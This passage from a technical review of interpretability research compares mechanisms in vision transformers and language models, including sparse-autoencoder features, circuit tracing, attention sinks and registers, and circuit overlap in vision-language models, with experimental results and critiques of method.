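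The links within a circuit are also less certain than its overall score. When the researchers removed a circuit's features from one layer of the supervised ViT, its later features weakened by 54.5% on the same kind of summary scale, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The published diagrams show only three features per layer, so a score averaged over many circuit sizes is weak evidence of how much those diagrams explain.

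### Why images are harder

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* names three obstacles that language-model researchers mostly avoid. One is that many visual features are hard to put into words. The vision researchers could often recognise what the image patches that most activated a feature had in common, but couldn't find a short description for it. Automatic labelling usually relies on CLIP to match features with a list of words, which works poorly for anything missing from the list or too subtle for CLIP. Features in language models are easier to describe because the examples that activate them are already text.

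Another obstacle is the number of tokens. A typical prompt in circuit research has one or two dozen, whereas a ViT with 16-pixel patches processes 196. Tracing every feature from every patch to every other patch would produce an enormous graph, so the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches. Together with a mathematical shortcut, this made the calculation about 200 times faster, so computing a circuit takes a few seconds. But the circuit can't show whether whiskers had to be next to an eye, or which patches passed information to the CLS token. It also leaves out the attention heads and MLPs, so it shows which features lead to which others, but not how.

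The third is that researchers rarely have a well-defined task to study in image classifiers. In language models, they can write a hundred prompts that all require the same step, such as naming a year later than 1799. A hundred photographs of tabbies share only the label. The classifier may recognise one tabby by its stripes and another by its face, and averaging over both could describe a mechanism that it uses for neither.

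### What happens when researchers suppress a feature

In the residual replacement model paper, the researchers tested the model on seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues. For example, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and the classifier partly relies on it to recognize them. Other cues included bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each class, the researchers examined the circuit for a single picture, identified the feature for the cue and removed it.

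| | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| Cue features removed | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, an existing method | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "freight car" score to a picture of a freight car than to a picture with only graffiti. The classifier ranked 14.6% of such pairs wrongly before the change and 9.6% afterwards, about a third fewer. SpuFix does slightly better, but it analyses all the training images for each class, whereas this method needed one image and a person to read the circuit.

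As in Su and colleagues' experiment, the small change in overall accuracy could hide a larger loss on a few classes. If the researchers removed all seven features at once and the whole loss fell on these seven classes, accuracy on them would have dropped by about 14 points. The table also compares the edits with another debiasing method but not with removing seven random features, though doing that would be unlikely to improve the ranking this much.

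Stevens and colleagues edit features more carefully. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so replacing $x$ with the rebuilt version could change the answer even without an edit. They therefore save the error $x - \hat{x}$, change the chosen feature, rebuild the activation and add the error back. Everything except the edited feature $i$ cancels out, leaving

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\, w_i$$

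where $w_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $f'_i$ its new value. Setting the feature to zero thus subtracts its contribution from each patch and changes nothing else at that layer.

In their main example, a bird classifier correctly labels a blue jay. The researchers select the wing, find a feature that is active on blue feathers in many pictures, and suppress it. The classifier then answers "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. This is the change one would expect from suppressing a feature for blue feathers. A random disturbance might also have changed the answer, but probably to a less suitable bird. The researchers also suppress features for things like sand or grass in a model that labels every part of a scene, and the labels on the rest of the scene stay the same.

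Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, also used suppression to trace circuits. They set a feature in one layer to zero, ran the next layer, and measured which features there weakened. This is slower than using gradients but avoids their noise. They named the features by comparing them with a list of concepts in CLIP's embedding space, from colours and edges to actions such as jumping. They also compared the features of correctly and wrongly classified pictures in 38 classes and sorted the failures into seven kinds, including misleading backgrounds and confusing a part with the whole.

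They give one worked example from Waterbirds:

| "Tree" feature | "Rock" feature | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53 (normal) | 2.46 (normal) | landbird | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | waterbird | 89% |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | landbird | 94% |

The bird is a waterbird, so removing the two land features corrects the mistake, and strengthening them makes it worse. But the background in this picture is misleading, so removing evidence of land was likely to help. The same edit could reduce accuracy on landbirds in front of trees, so evaluating it as a remedy would require measuring worst-group accuracy.

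### How much depends on the model

A feature in one ViT may have no counterpart in another. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on pictures of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they searched DINOv2 for an equivalent, the best candidate was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. CLIP was trained on captions, many of which presumably named countries, while DINOv2 was trained without captions.

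*ViSAEBench*, a benchmark by Gohil, Sheng and Feng (ICML 2026), scored 60 SAEs on seven metrics. The SAEs were all trained on the same ImageNet pictures, using five ViT-B models that had themselves been trained in four different ways. The choice of ViT explained over 60% of the variation between SAEs on five of the metrics, and over 90% on three of those. The SAE's own settings mattered more than the choice of ViT only for reconstruction error.

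Gohil and colleagues found strong spatial structure in the SAE features of four of the five ViTs they studied. The exception was a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches of a picture. Its features showed no more spatial structure than chance would produce, under any setting they tried. All five models have nearly the same architecture, so the difference must come from training.

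Training one SAE on a ViT and another on a language model is therefore a risky way to compare images with text. A difference between the SAEs could come from the domain or from the particular models, since the benchmark shows that two ViTs can differ just as clearly. A fair comparison would need several models of each kind, preferably in pairs with similar training. A masked autoencoder, for example, is more like a language model that fills in missing words than one that predicts the next word.

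Gohil and colleagues also found that two standard measures of quality are unreliable for vision. Across the five ViTs, reconstruction error diverged substantially from how well a model still performed its tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The SAEs that best separated similar classes were also not the ones whose features each responded to one consistent thing, the property that language-model researchers value most. For example, a feature can respond consistently to fur without helping to distinguish a tabby from a tiger cat.

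### Are features straight directions?

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, most of them nearly at right angles to each other. Under this view, a feature gets stronger as the activation moves further along its direction, without limit.

Fel and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 fits this description. Their SAE used only eight of its 32,000 features per token but accounted for over 88% of the variation in the activations, so the description works reasonably well as an approximation. But other findings did not match it. Pairs of feature directions were more alike than in a random set or in one spread out as evenly as possible. The directions were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than expected, and those useful for the same task tended to lie close together. Three features that encoded position were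 weakly active almost everywhere, so not all features are sparse. Within one image, the patch vectors varied smoothly between a few extreme points, even after the researchers removed position information.

Some of this may come from the SAE. Fel and colleagues required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, to make the features more reproducible. Real activations cluster, so averages of them would too. The smooth variation between patches is better evidence, because the researchers found it in the activations themselves.

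They propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In this account, a concept is a landmark or a region, and an activation expresses the concept by being near it. The idea comes from how attention works. A head outputs a weighted average of vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. Its output must therefore lie inside the shape that has those vectors as its corners. The model adds the outputs of all the heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their shapes, which is the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each:

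$$X = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m$$

Suppose one head can output any mixture of (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another any mixture of (0, 0) and (0, 2). Their sum can be any point in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. Steering an activation to the right brings it closer to the landmarks on that side until it reaches the edge. Steering it further moves it to points the heads can't produce.

Fel and colleagues suggest that this explains why steering with SAE features often stops working, or backfires, at high strengths. It might, but straight features could behave the same way, because layer normalisation limits the effect of a very long vector and extreme activations can disrupt later layers whatever the geometry.

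The argument from attention also applies to every transformer, including language models and networks with random weights, so it can't explain a difference between images and text. It covers only part of the residual stream, because the MLPs add vectors that need not be averages. The corners of each head's shape also change from one input to the next, so to support the hypothesis as an account of concepts, researchers have to show that the landmarks stay the same across images.

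The evidence so far consists of three early tests. In the first, about ten landmarks per image rebuilt the patch vectors at least as well as the SAE, though fitting landmarks to one image is easier than finding features shared by all images. In the second, the strengths of the landmarks formed blocks, as expected if landmarks belong to separate groups such as "animal" and "position". In the third, a straight line between two activations left the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stayed inside. This counts against simple straight-line mixing, but it does not easily fit the hypothesis either, because a straight line between two points in a Minkowski sum of convex shapes always stays inside it. The result is consistent with the hypothesis only if real activations fill just part of the shape, for example its faces, or if different images use different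 groups of landmarks.

Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers can't recover the original shapes from the activations alone. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles, so it could come from three concepts with two extremes each or from two concepts with three extremes each. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers will also need the outputs and attention weights of individual heads.

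DINOv2 may be an unusually favourable case because its training compares each image and patch with large sets of learned prototypes, which could itself create landmarks. Running the same tests on a supervised ViT and a language model would separate the effect of this training from the effect of attention.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made polysemantic neurons famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. He returned to InceptionV1, where he had helped find the neuron for cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In the original example of superposition, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, from which later layers could read it. Cammarata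 says no later neuron reads that combination.

He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had understood almost none of them in the original. Superposition predicts that a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. He tested this by training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found instead that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for different kinds of car.

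An audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately. By the audit's estimate, about 90% of these ends have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Earlier results were far worse. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project that year, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

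Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", extended this to "diy", and finally also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

This is a problem for Cammarata's figures, because almost any two things are related in some way, and a researcher who expects a connection will usually find one. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

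*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from his company, Goodfire, applies stricter tests to a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers (MLPs of which only some process each token). The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so it relies mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to explain. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text will seldom fit the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced it with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also found some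 neurons that really are polysemantic.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a second summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports less favorable responses to the essay from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) describes Nanda as disputing the essay, which sounds stronger than his comment.

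The companion paper came after Potts's reply and answers part of it, because descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour are more than a hunch. Hilton's objection still applies. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain a model's answer, which depends on how thousands of neurons act together. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

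The essay's approach is useful for comparing images with text mainly because MLP neurons are part of the model, so researchers could compare them without first training an SAE and worrying about its settings. But its main results come from a convolutional network and a language model, each of which only partly resembles a vision transformer, and the companion paper studies only language. Tigges and colleagues' tests would be harder to apply to a ViT's MLP neurons than to a language model's, because the descriptions would have to put visual patterns into words.

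## Which mechanisms known from language models have been found in vision transformers?

The closest match between language models and ViTs is the attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention regardless of its content. Researchers have tested it with the same intervention in both kinds of model. For most other mechanisms, the evidence is weaker or nobody has yet run matching experiments in both. An SAE feature alone doesn't establish a mechanism, because it shows that a ViT represents something but not what the model does with it.

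### Predictions that form layer by layer

In a language model, the logit lens usually shows the next word emerging gradually, with the eventual answer rising through the ranking as depth increases. Vilas and colleagues looked for the same progression in seven ViTs. They scored each token at each layer by how highly it ranked the correct class:

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a correct class in 101st place still gives 0.9, so a high average doesn't mean the model is close to predicting the correct class.

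Average scores rose with depth in all seven models, for both the CLS token and the patches. Some rise was certain for the CLS token, because training pushes its final vector towards the row for the correct class. In most of these models, training doesn't do this to the patch vectors, so the rise in their scores is better evidence.

Patches showing the object reached the correct class earlier than background patches, although both did well in the deepest layers. To test whether the background patches were only copying the answer from the object, the researchers removed the object's patches from the input of ViT-B/32. The correct class still ranked first for 38.7% of the background patches, down from 56.2%. The model had evidently learned which backgrounds go with which classes, though the outline of the gap may also have helped.

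By this measurement, the pattern is the same in language models and vision transformers. However, the measurement only shows the depth at which an answer appears, and two models could reach the answer at the same depth through different computations.

Vilas and colleagues also trained a separate linear classifier for each token position and layer. These classifiers often identified the class better than the model's own class rows did, but their scores didn't significantly predict which patches the model relied on. Researchers can therefore extract information from a ViT that it doesn't use, which matters for several of the mechanisms below.

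### MLPs as key-value memories

The key-value description fits any MLP, so comparing language models with ViTs requires examining what the keys and values contain. In language models, some values promote words related to the topic that their keys detect. Vilas and colleagues tested the values in ViTs by comparing them with the class rows. In deeper layers, the best-matching value for each class was significantly closer to that class's row than the best match in a model with random weights.

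They then checked whether the model used these values on real images. For each token, they took the five most active keys and checked whether the paired values ranked the correct class among their top five. In the MLPs, this happened most often in or near the second-to-last layers, and more often on images that the model classified correctly. In the same layers, between 50% and 70% of the MLP's top predictions matched the top prediction of one of these five values. The rest were blends of several values.

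The peak probably comes before the last layer because the CLS token last takes information from the patches in the final attention block, so the final MLP's changes to the patches can't affect the classification. During training, a language model predicts a word at every position, so its final MLP matters at all of them.

The values in ViTs are thus analogous to those in language models. Vilas and colleagues did not interpret the keys, which respond to visual patterns that have no standard names. They also didn't switch any memories off to test whether the memories affect classification, so it might just be that clear pictures both activate the right memories and are easy to classify. One ViT, which averages its patches instead of using a CLS token, showed little sign of these memories.

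### Attention sinks and registers

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In language models, much of it then goes to the first token, whatever the word is, and in some models to full stops or line breaks.

These tokens often contain a few enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied these values in both language models and ViTs. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer were massive when the input was a short sentence, and the largest was more than 10,000 times the median. Setting those four to zero in one layer lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages over many texts left it at 68.94%. The model needs these values to work well, but they carry no information about the particular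 text, so they act as constants.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect, found while investigating bright spots in ViT attention maps. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2.4% of patch tokens ended up with vectors far longer than the rest. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

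To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. Classifiers given an outlier were less accurate than those given an ordinary patch at predicting the token's position (22.8% against 41.7%), but much more accurate at identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph (79.1% against 17.1%). The researchers concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, so they trained ViTs with extra blank tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead. The outliers disappeared from the patches. On one benchmark, the success rate of an object-finding method rose from 35.3% to 55.4% of images with DINOv2, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

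Sun, Chen and colleagues gave a different account of what these tokens do. They repeated their language-model experiment on a CLIP ViT and got the same pattern. Setting the two largest activations to zero lowered accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages hardly changed it. In four DINOv2 models with registers, they also fixed every register, at every layer, to its average over 10,000 images. The registers could then no longer carry any information about the image, but ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

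These results are compatible if the tokens contain information about the image that the model doesn't need for classification. The experiment with fixed registers measured only ImageNet accuracy, so the information might still matter for tasks such as labelling each part of a scene.

#### Two jobs for one attention pattern

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that attention sinks in ViTs have two functions. Some let a head do nothing. Others add roughly the same vector to every token, which the researchers call broadcasting. The two kinds look identical in an attention map, so telling them apart requires looking at the sink's value, which is the vector the head copies from it.

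Suppose that a group of tokens each give at least $1 - \epsilon$ of their attention to the sink, that the head's output for each has length at most $\delta$, and that no value is longer than $V$. The length of the sink's value $v_s$ must then satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the longest value has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.16. A head that uses a sink to do nothing therefore needs the sink's value to be very short. In broadcasting, the sink's value has a normal length, and each token receives a multiple of it.

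In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks fell into two groups that fit these descriptions. Those in early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, and those in deeper layers mostly broadcast. Interventions supported this distinction. Setting a short value to zero changed the final patch vectors very little, but replacing it with an ordinary value disrupted them. Setting a broadcast value to zero changed them substantially. Replacing it with a sink's value from another image had much less effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image. This agrees with Sun, Chen and colleagues, who found that sink tokens in Llama 2 7B add nearly the same vector at every position.

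Fesser and colleagues also trained a ViT whose heads could reduce their own output through a gate. The do-nothing sinks disappeared, as expected if the gates had replaced them, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

#### How general the outliers are

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated Darcet and colleagues' tests on more models. They counted the longest 2% of token vectors in each model as outliers and trained classifiers on one token per image. The table shows ImageNet accuracy:

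| Model | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M (trained with labels) | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 model has no clear outliers, so the tiny difference there is a useful control. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M have outliers even though they are not large, which is evidence against the original suggestion that only large models develop them. Swin and PVT work at several resolutions instead of keeping one grid of patches throughout. In PVT, the outliers were worse than ordinary patches.

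Baxevanakis and colleagues also found patches in one DINOv2 model that attracted a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and attention sinks occur together in language models largely because of where transformers apply layer normalisation, and that changing this design separates them.

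*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in one MLP, which were consistently very active on the outlier patches. The researchers could move the outliers to any patch by changing where such neurons were active, while changing random neurons had little effect. Setting the neurons to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activity to an extra blank token kept accuracy at 71.3%, even though the model had never been trained with such a token.

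Sinks in ViTs and language models therefore have closely analogous mechanisms, with good causal evidence in both. They differ mainly in where they form, a contrast that the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also draws. In a GPT-style model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Every position in a ViT can attend to every patch, and the model loses little information by using a patch of plain sky as a sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues give a similar reason for the sinks that some language models place on full stops.

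Image tokens can also become sinks inside a vision-language model, but this is limited evidence about ViTs because how much attention the sinks receive seems to depend on the language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares two models that share an image encoder but have different language models. Sinks received 2% of the attention within the image in one and 24% in the other.

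### Induction heads and backup heads

Induction completes a repeated pattern by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports an induction circuit in Mamba, a language model that has no attention heads and instead carries a running state from token to token. The circuit has much the same structure as in transformers, except that Mamba often writes a token's information into the state one position late. Since induction appears without attention, it probably arises more from the task of predicting text than from the transformer's design.

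If so, there is little reason to expect it in an image classifier, which never has to predict the next patch. The ViT studies by Vilas, Żukowska, Lepori and their colleagues did not test for it. A masked autoencoder would be a more promising place to look, because it learns to fill in missing patches and could sometimes do so by copying.

Researchers could test for induction by showing the model a grid of unrelated patches in which A appears beside B, then A again beside a gap. Filling the gap with B would suggest induction. A grid of repeated texture would not work as a test, because the model could fill the gap by continuing the texture. Researchers would then need to find a head that marks B with its neighbour A, and show that disabling it stops a later head from copying B. A ViT has some of what this mechanism needs, since its early layers contain features for individual rows, columns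 and patches.

A ViT would have backup heads if switching off a head that supports "tabby cat" made later heads add more to that class's score. The CLIP ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues can't test for this because they replaced only each head's direct contribution to the output. Later heads still received the original residual stream, so their contributions couldn't change. To test for backup heads, researchers would have to switch a head off during the forward pass and compare all later heads' contributions with and without it. They would also have to hold the layer normalisation scale fixed, because removing a large contribution shortens the stream and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains, which can look like compensation.

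Redundancy alone is weaker evidence of backup heads, because two heads may each supply enough information for a correct answer without either changing when the other fails. The variation between Żukowska and colleagues' circuits could reflect this kind of redundancy, so it doesn't establish that ViTs have backup heads.

### Comparing two objects

Language models have circuits that relate one part of a text to another. For example, the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary includes heads that detect the repeated name. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) studies a visual task that also requires relating parts of the input: a ViT must decide whether two objects have the same shape and colour. Each object filled exactly one or four patches, so that the researchers could alter it almost as easily as a word.

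A second, harder task uses two pairs of objects. The right answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, so the model has to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. After further training on the two tasks, CLIP and DINOv2 models scored at least 97% on each.

In CLIP, attention from an object's patches stayed mostly within the object in the early layers, peaking at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked at layer 5 or 6, depending on the task. On the harder task, attention between the two pairs came next. One would expect a model to do the steps in this order, but attention patterns don't show what the heads copy.

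The researchers therefore searched for separate parts of the residual stream that stored colour and shape. When they took a picture of a red circle and a blue circle and replaced the second object's colour information with "red" from another picture, CLIP output "same". These swaps worked in the early layers but failed from about layer 5, presumably because the model had already made the comparison. Swapping in sums of real colour or shape vectors also worked well, but random vectors failed completely. The comparison thus generalises to some unseen combinations, within limits.

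On the harder task, adding a "different" direction at layer 5 reversed the model's judgement of a matching pair. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, as expected. In later layers, a linear classifier could still read the judgement for each pair, but changing the encoded judgement no longer reliably altered the model's answer.

ViTs trained from scratch did much worse, so Lepori and colleagues tried training the missing stages directly. One extra training signal rewarded separate storage of colour and shape, and the other rewarded attention in the expected order:

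| Task | Extra training signal | Test accuracy | Accuracy on new shape and colour combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | none | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | separate storage | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | attention order | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | none | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | separate storage | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | attention order | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two pairs | both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

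Either signal was enough for the simple task, but the harder task needed both. This is unusually direct evidence that the stages help a model perform the task.

It is less clear whether language models use the same mechanism. Lepori and colleagues found stages of processing but left identifying the individual heads and MLPs that carry them out to future work. Researchers could make the comparison by giving a language model the same task with a written description of the objects, then swapping "red" for "blue" in its residual stream in the same way. Until someone does this, the known similarity is limited to the broad steps of gathering items' properties and comparing them.

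### Recognising anger from fire

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how a ViT recognises concepts that have no fixed appearance. For example, an icon for "angry" might show a red face and flames. They proposed that the model first recognises these concrete things, then uses them as evidence for the abstract concept. They call this metonymic, after the figure of speech that refers to something by naming a thing associated with it.

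The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoders make it possible to trace how one MLP's features affect those in later layers, and this way of tracing was developed on language models. Starting from the score for "angry", they passed credit backwards in proportion to each feature's contribution. If "upset face" contributed 3 and "pink" contributed 1, those features would get 75% and 25% of the credit, and the researchers would divide each share among earlier features in the same way.

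One study traced circuits for 100 concepts in each of three groups of icons, with ten icons per concept. In CLIP, features for colours and simple shapes received the most attribution in every layer, but the share for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. Icons that were mainly written words had a distinct route, from simple visual features to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, as one might expect, since it was trained without captions.

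Adding noise to the features on the most important paths lowered the probability of the correct concept. At one noise level, adding noise to features with half of the total credit cut that probability about sevenfold. The effect was several orders of magnitude smaller for matched random features, so the paths identified as important do affect the answer.

The interpretation of the paths is less certain, because the labelling method was biased towards it. A language model listed things visible in the icons for each concept. The researchers labelled features by matching their activity to these lists, and allowed only labels for things present in the icon being traced. A circuit for "angry" in an icon with flames is therefore likely to contain a feature labelled "fire", whatever that feature does.

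Ding and colleagues had three annotators check the links between concrete and abstract concepts. Where a majority agreed, the concrete concept had a specific relation to the abstract one in 74.6% of links, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired it with the wrong abstract concept. But designers put flames in icons for anger because the two are related, so any object visible in an icon would tend to pass this test. A better control would be objects in the same icon that received little credit.

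The researchers also found almost no correlation (about 0.07) between a concrete concept's credit and how often it appeared with the abstract word in training captions. They infer that the circuits come from the model's own organisation of visual and semantic information. This is only modest evidence for that inference, because imprecise feature labels would also weaken the correlation. They did not compare the model with a language model, so it is unclear whether a language model would link "fire" to "angry" through similar steps.

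### Do different networks learn the same things?

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the universality hypothesis, Olah and colleagues' conjecture that different networks learn similar features and circuits, by training SAEs on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer language model of similar size. They ran both models on the same million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely:

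$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(p_i, m_j)$$

Here $p_i$ and $m_j$ are the activations of a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature over all the tokens. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, and SAEs vary even when researchers train them on the same model. The researchers therefore measured several baselines:

| Features compared with Pythia's | Average best correlation |
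|---|---|
| Random features, equally sparse | below 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| Same Pythia, with a second set of SAEs | 0.806 |

Most of the gap below a perfect score of 1 comes from the SAEs themselves. Retraining the model lowers the score by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by only about 0.04 more. Matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths. However, both models learned from the same text, split into the same tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of architecture while holding the data fixed.

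ViTs with similar architectures can differ greatly if they are trained differently. The masked autoencoder was the only model in Gohil and colleagues' benchmark whose features lacked spatial structure. Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in a larger masked autoencoder, although CLIP and DINOv2 had them. Instead, one of the masked autoencoder's coordinates was large for every token. Together with the Mamba results, these findings suggest that what a network learns depends more on its data and training task than on its architecture, which would make universality between text and images less likely.

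Convolutional networks and ViTs have been compared much less systematically. The best example is the curve detector in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, where both the features and the circuits match, but researchers chose it because they already knew what to look for. Since both networks can process the same photographs, someone could measure how strongly each feature in one correlates with its closest match in the other, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did for text.

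A language model and a ViT have no inputs in common, so the same measurement won't work. Researchers could instead use captioned photographs, comparing a ViT feature's average activity over the picture with a language model feature's average activity over the caption. This would find features for shared subjects such as dogs or beaches, but it would miss a mechanism like induction, which depends on the order of the tokens rather than their subject.

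## When one model reads both images and text, does it use the same components for both?

A vision-language model (VLM) avoids the lack of shared inputs because one network processes both the photograph and the caption. Most VLMs have a small adapter, sometimes just one matrix, between the image encoder (usually a ViT) and the language model. The adapter converts the encoder's patch vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the size the language model takes as input.

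Researchers can ask a vision-language model (VLM) how many bananas are in a picture, ask the same question about a list of words, and compare the components that its language model uses each time. Both tasks use the same weights, so differences in architecture or training can't explain a difference in the components used. The comparison covers only the language model, though, because text never passes through the image encoder.

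### Five tasks in two formats

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five tasks. In one, the model counted how many of seven objects were of a given type, with the objects shown either in a generated picture or as a list of words. In the arithmetic task, the picture was just the calculation printed on a white background. The other tasks were naming the colour of an object given its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

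The three models were usually more accurate with text, and the researchers wanted to explain this gap. Each cell gives accuracy with text, then with images:

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour order | Facts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-VL | 79.3%, 70.9% | 99.2%, 67.6% | 86.8%, 74.2% | 73.5%, 68.1% | 97.4%, 92.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3%, 66.1% | 25.7%, 22.7% | 77.4%, 80.6% | 83.4%, 45.0% | 98.3%, 69.7% |
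| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3%, 73.4% | 99.0%, 87.5% | 76.1%, 46.0% | 80.7%, 66.5% | 98.7%, 92.6% |

The researchers looked for a circuit for each model, task and format. They defined a component as one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position in the prompt. They scored components with a version of EAP-IG, using another prompt from the same task with a different answer as the altered input. They kept the smallest set of high-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80%, measured by how much higher the model scored the right answer than the other prompt's answer. The text circuits contained 1–20% of all components and the image circuits 3–20%. No image circuit was smaller than its text counterpart, probably because a picture takes more positions.

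### How much the circuits overlap

Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three sub-circuits by position. The data positions hold the image or the text that replaces it, the query positions hold the question, and the answer position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. The question is nearly the same in both formats, so its positions match up. Words don't correspond to particular image patches, so at the data positions the researchers compared only which heads and neurons appeared, ignoring their exact positions.

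They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity $J$, separately for heads and neurons, and averaged the two results. Since large circuits overlap more by chance, they also measured the similarity $J_{\text{rand}}$ of random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled:

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{rand}}}{1 - J_{\text{rand}}}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 components at the answer position, and the text and image circuits each use 100 of them, with 40 in common. Then $J$ is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random sets of 100 would share about 10 components, giving a $J$ of 10/190, or about 0.05. After correcting for this chance overlap, the overlap is about 21%, although each circuit shares 40% of its components with the other.

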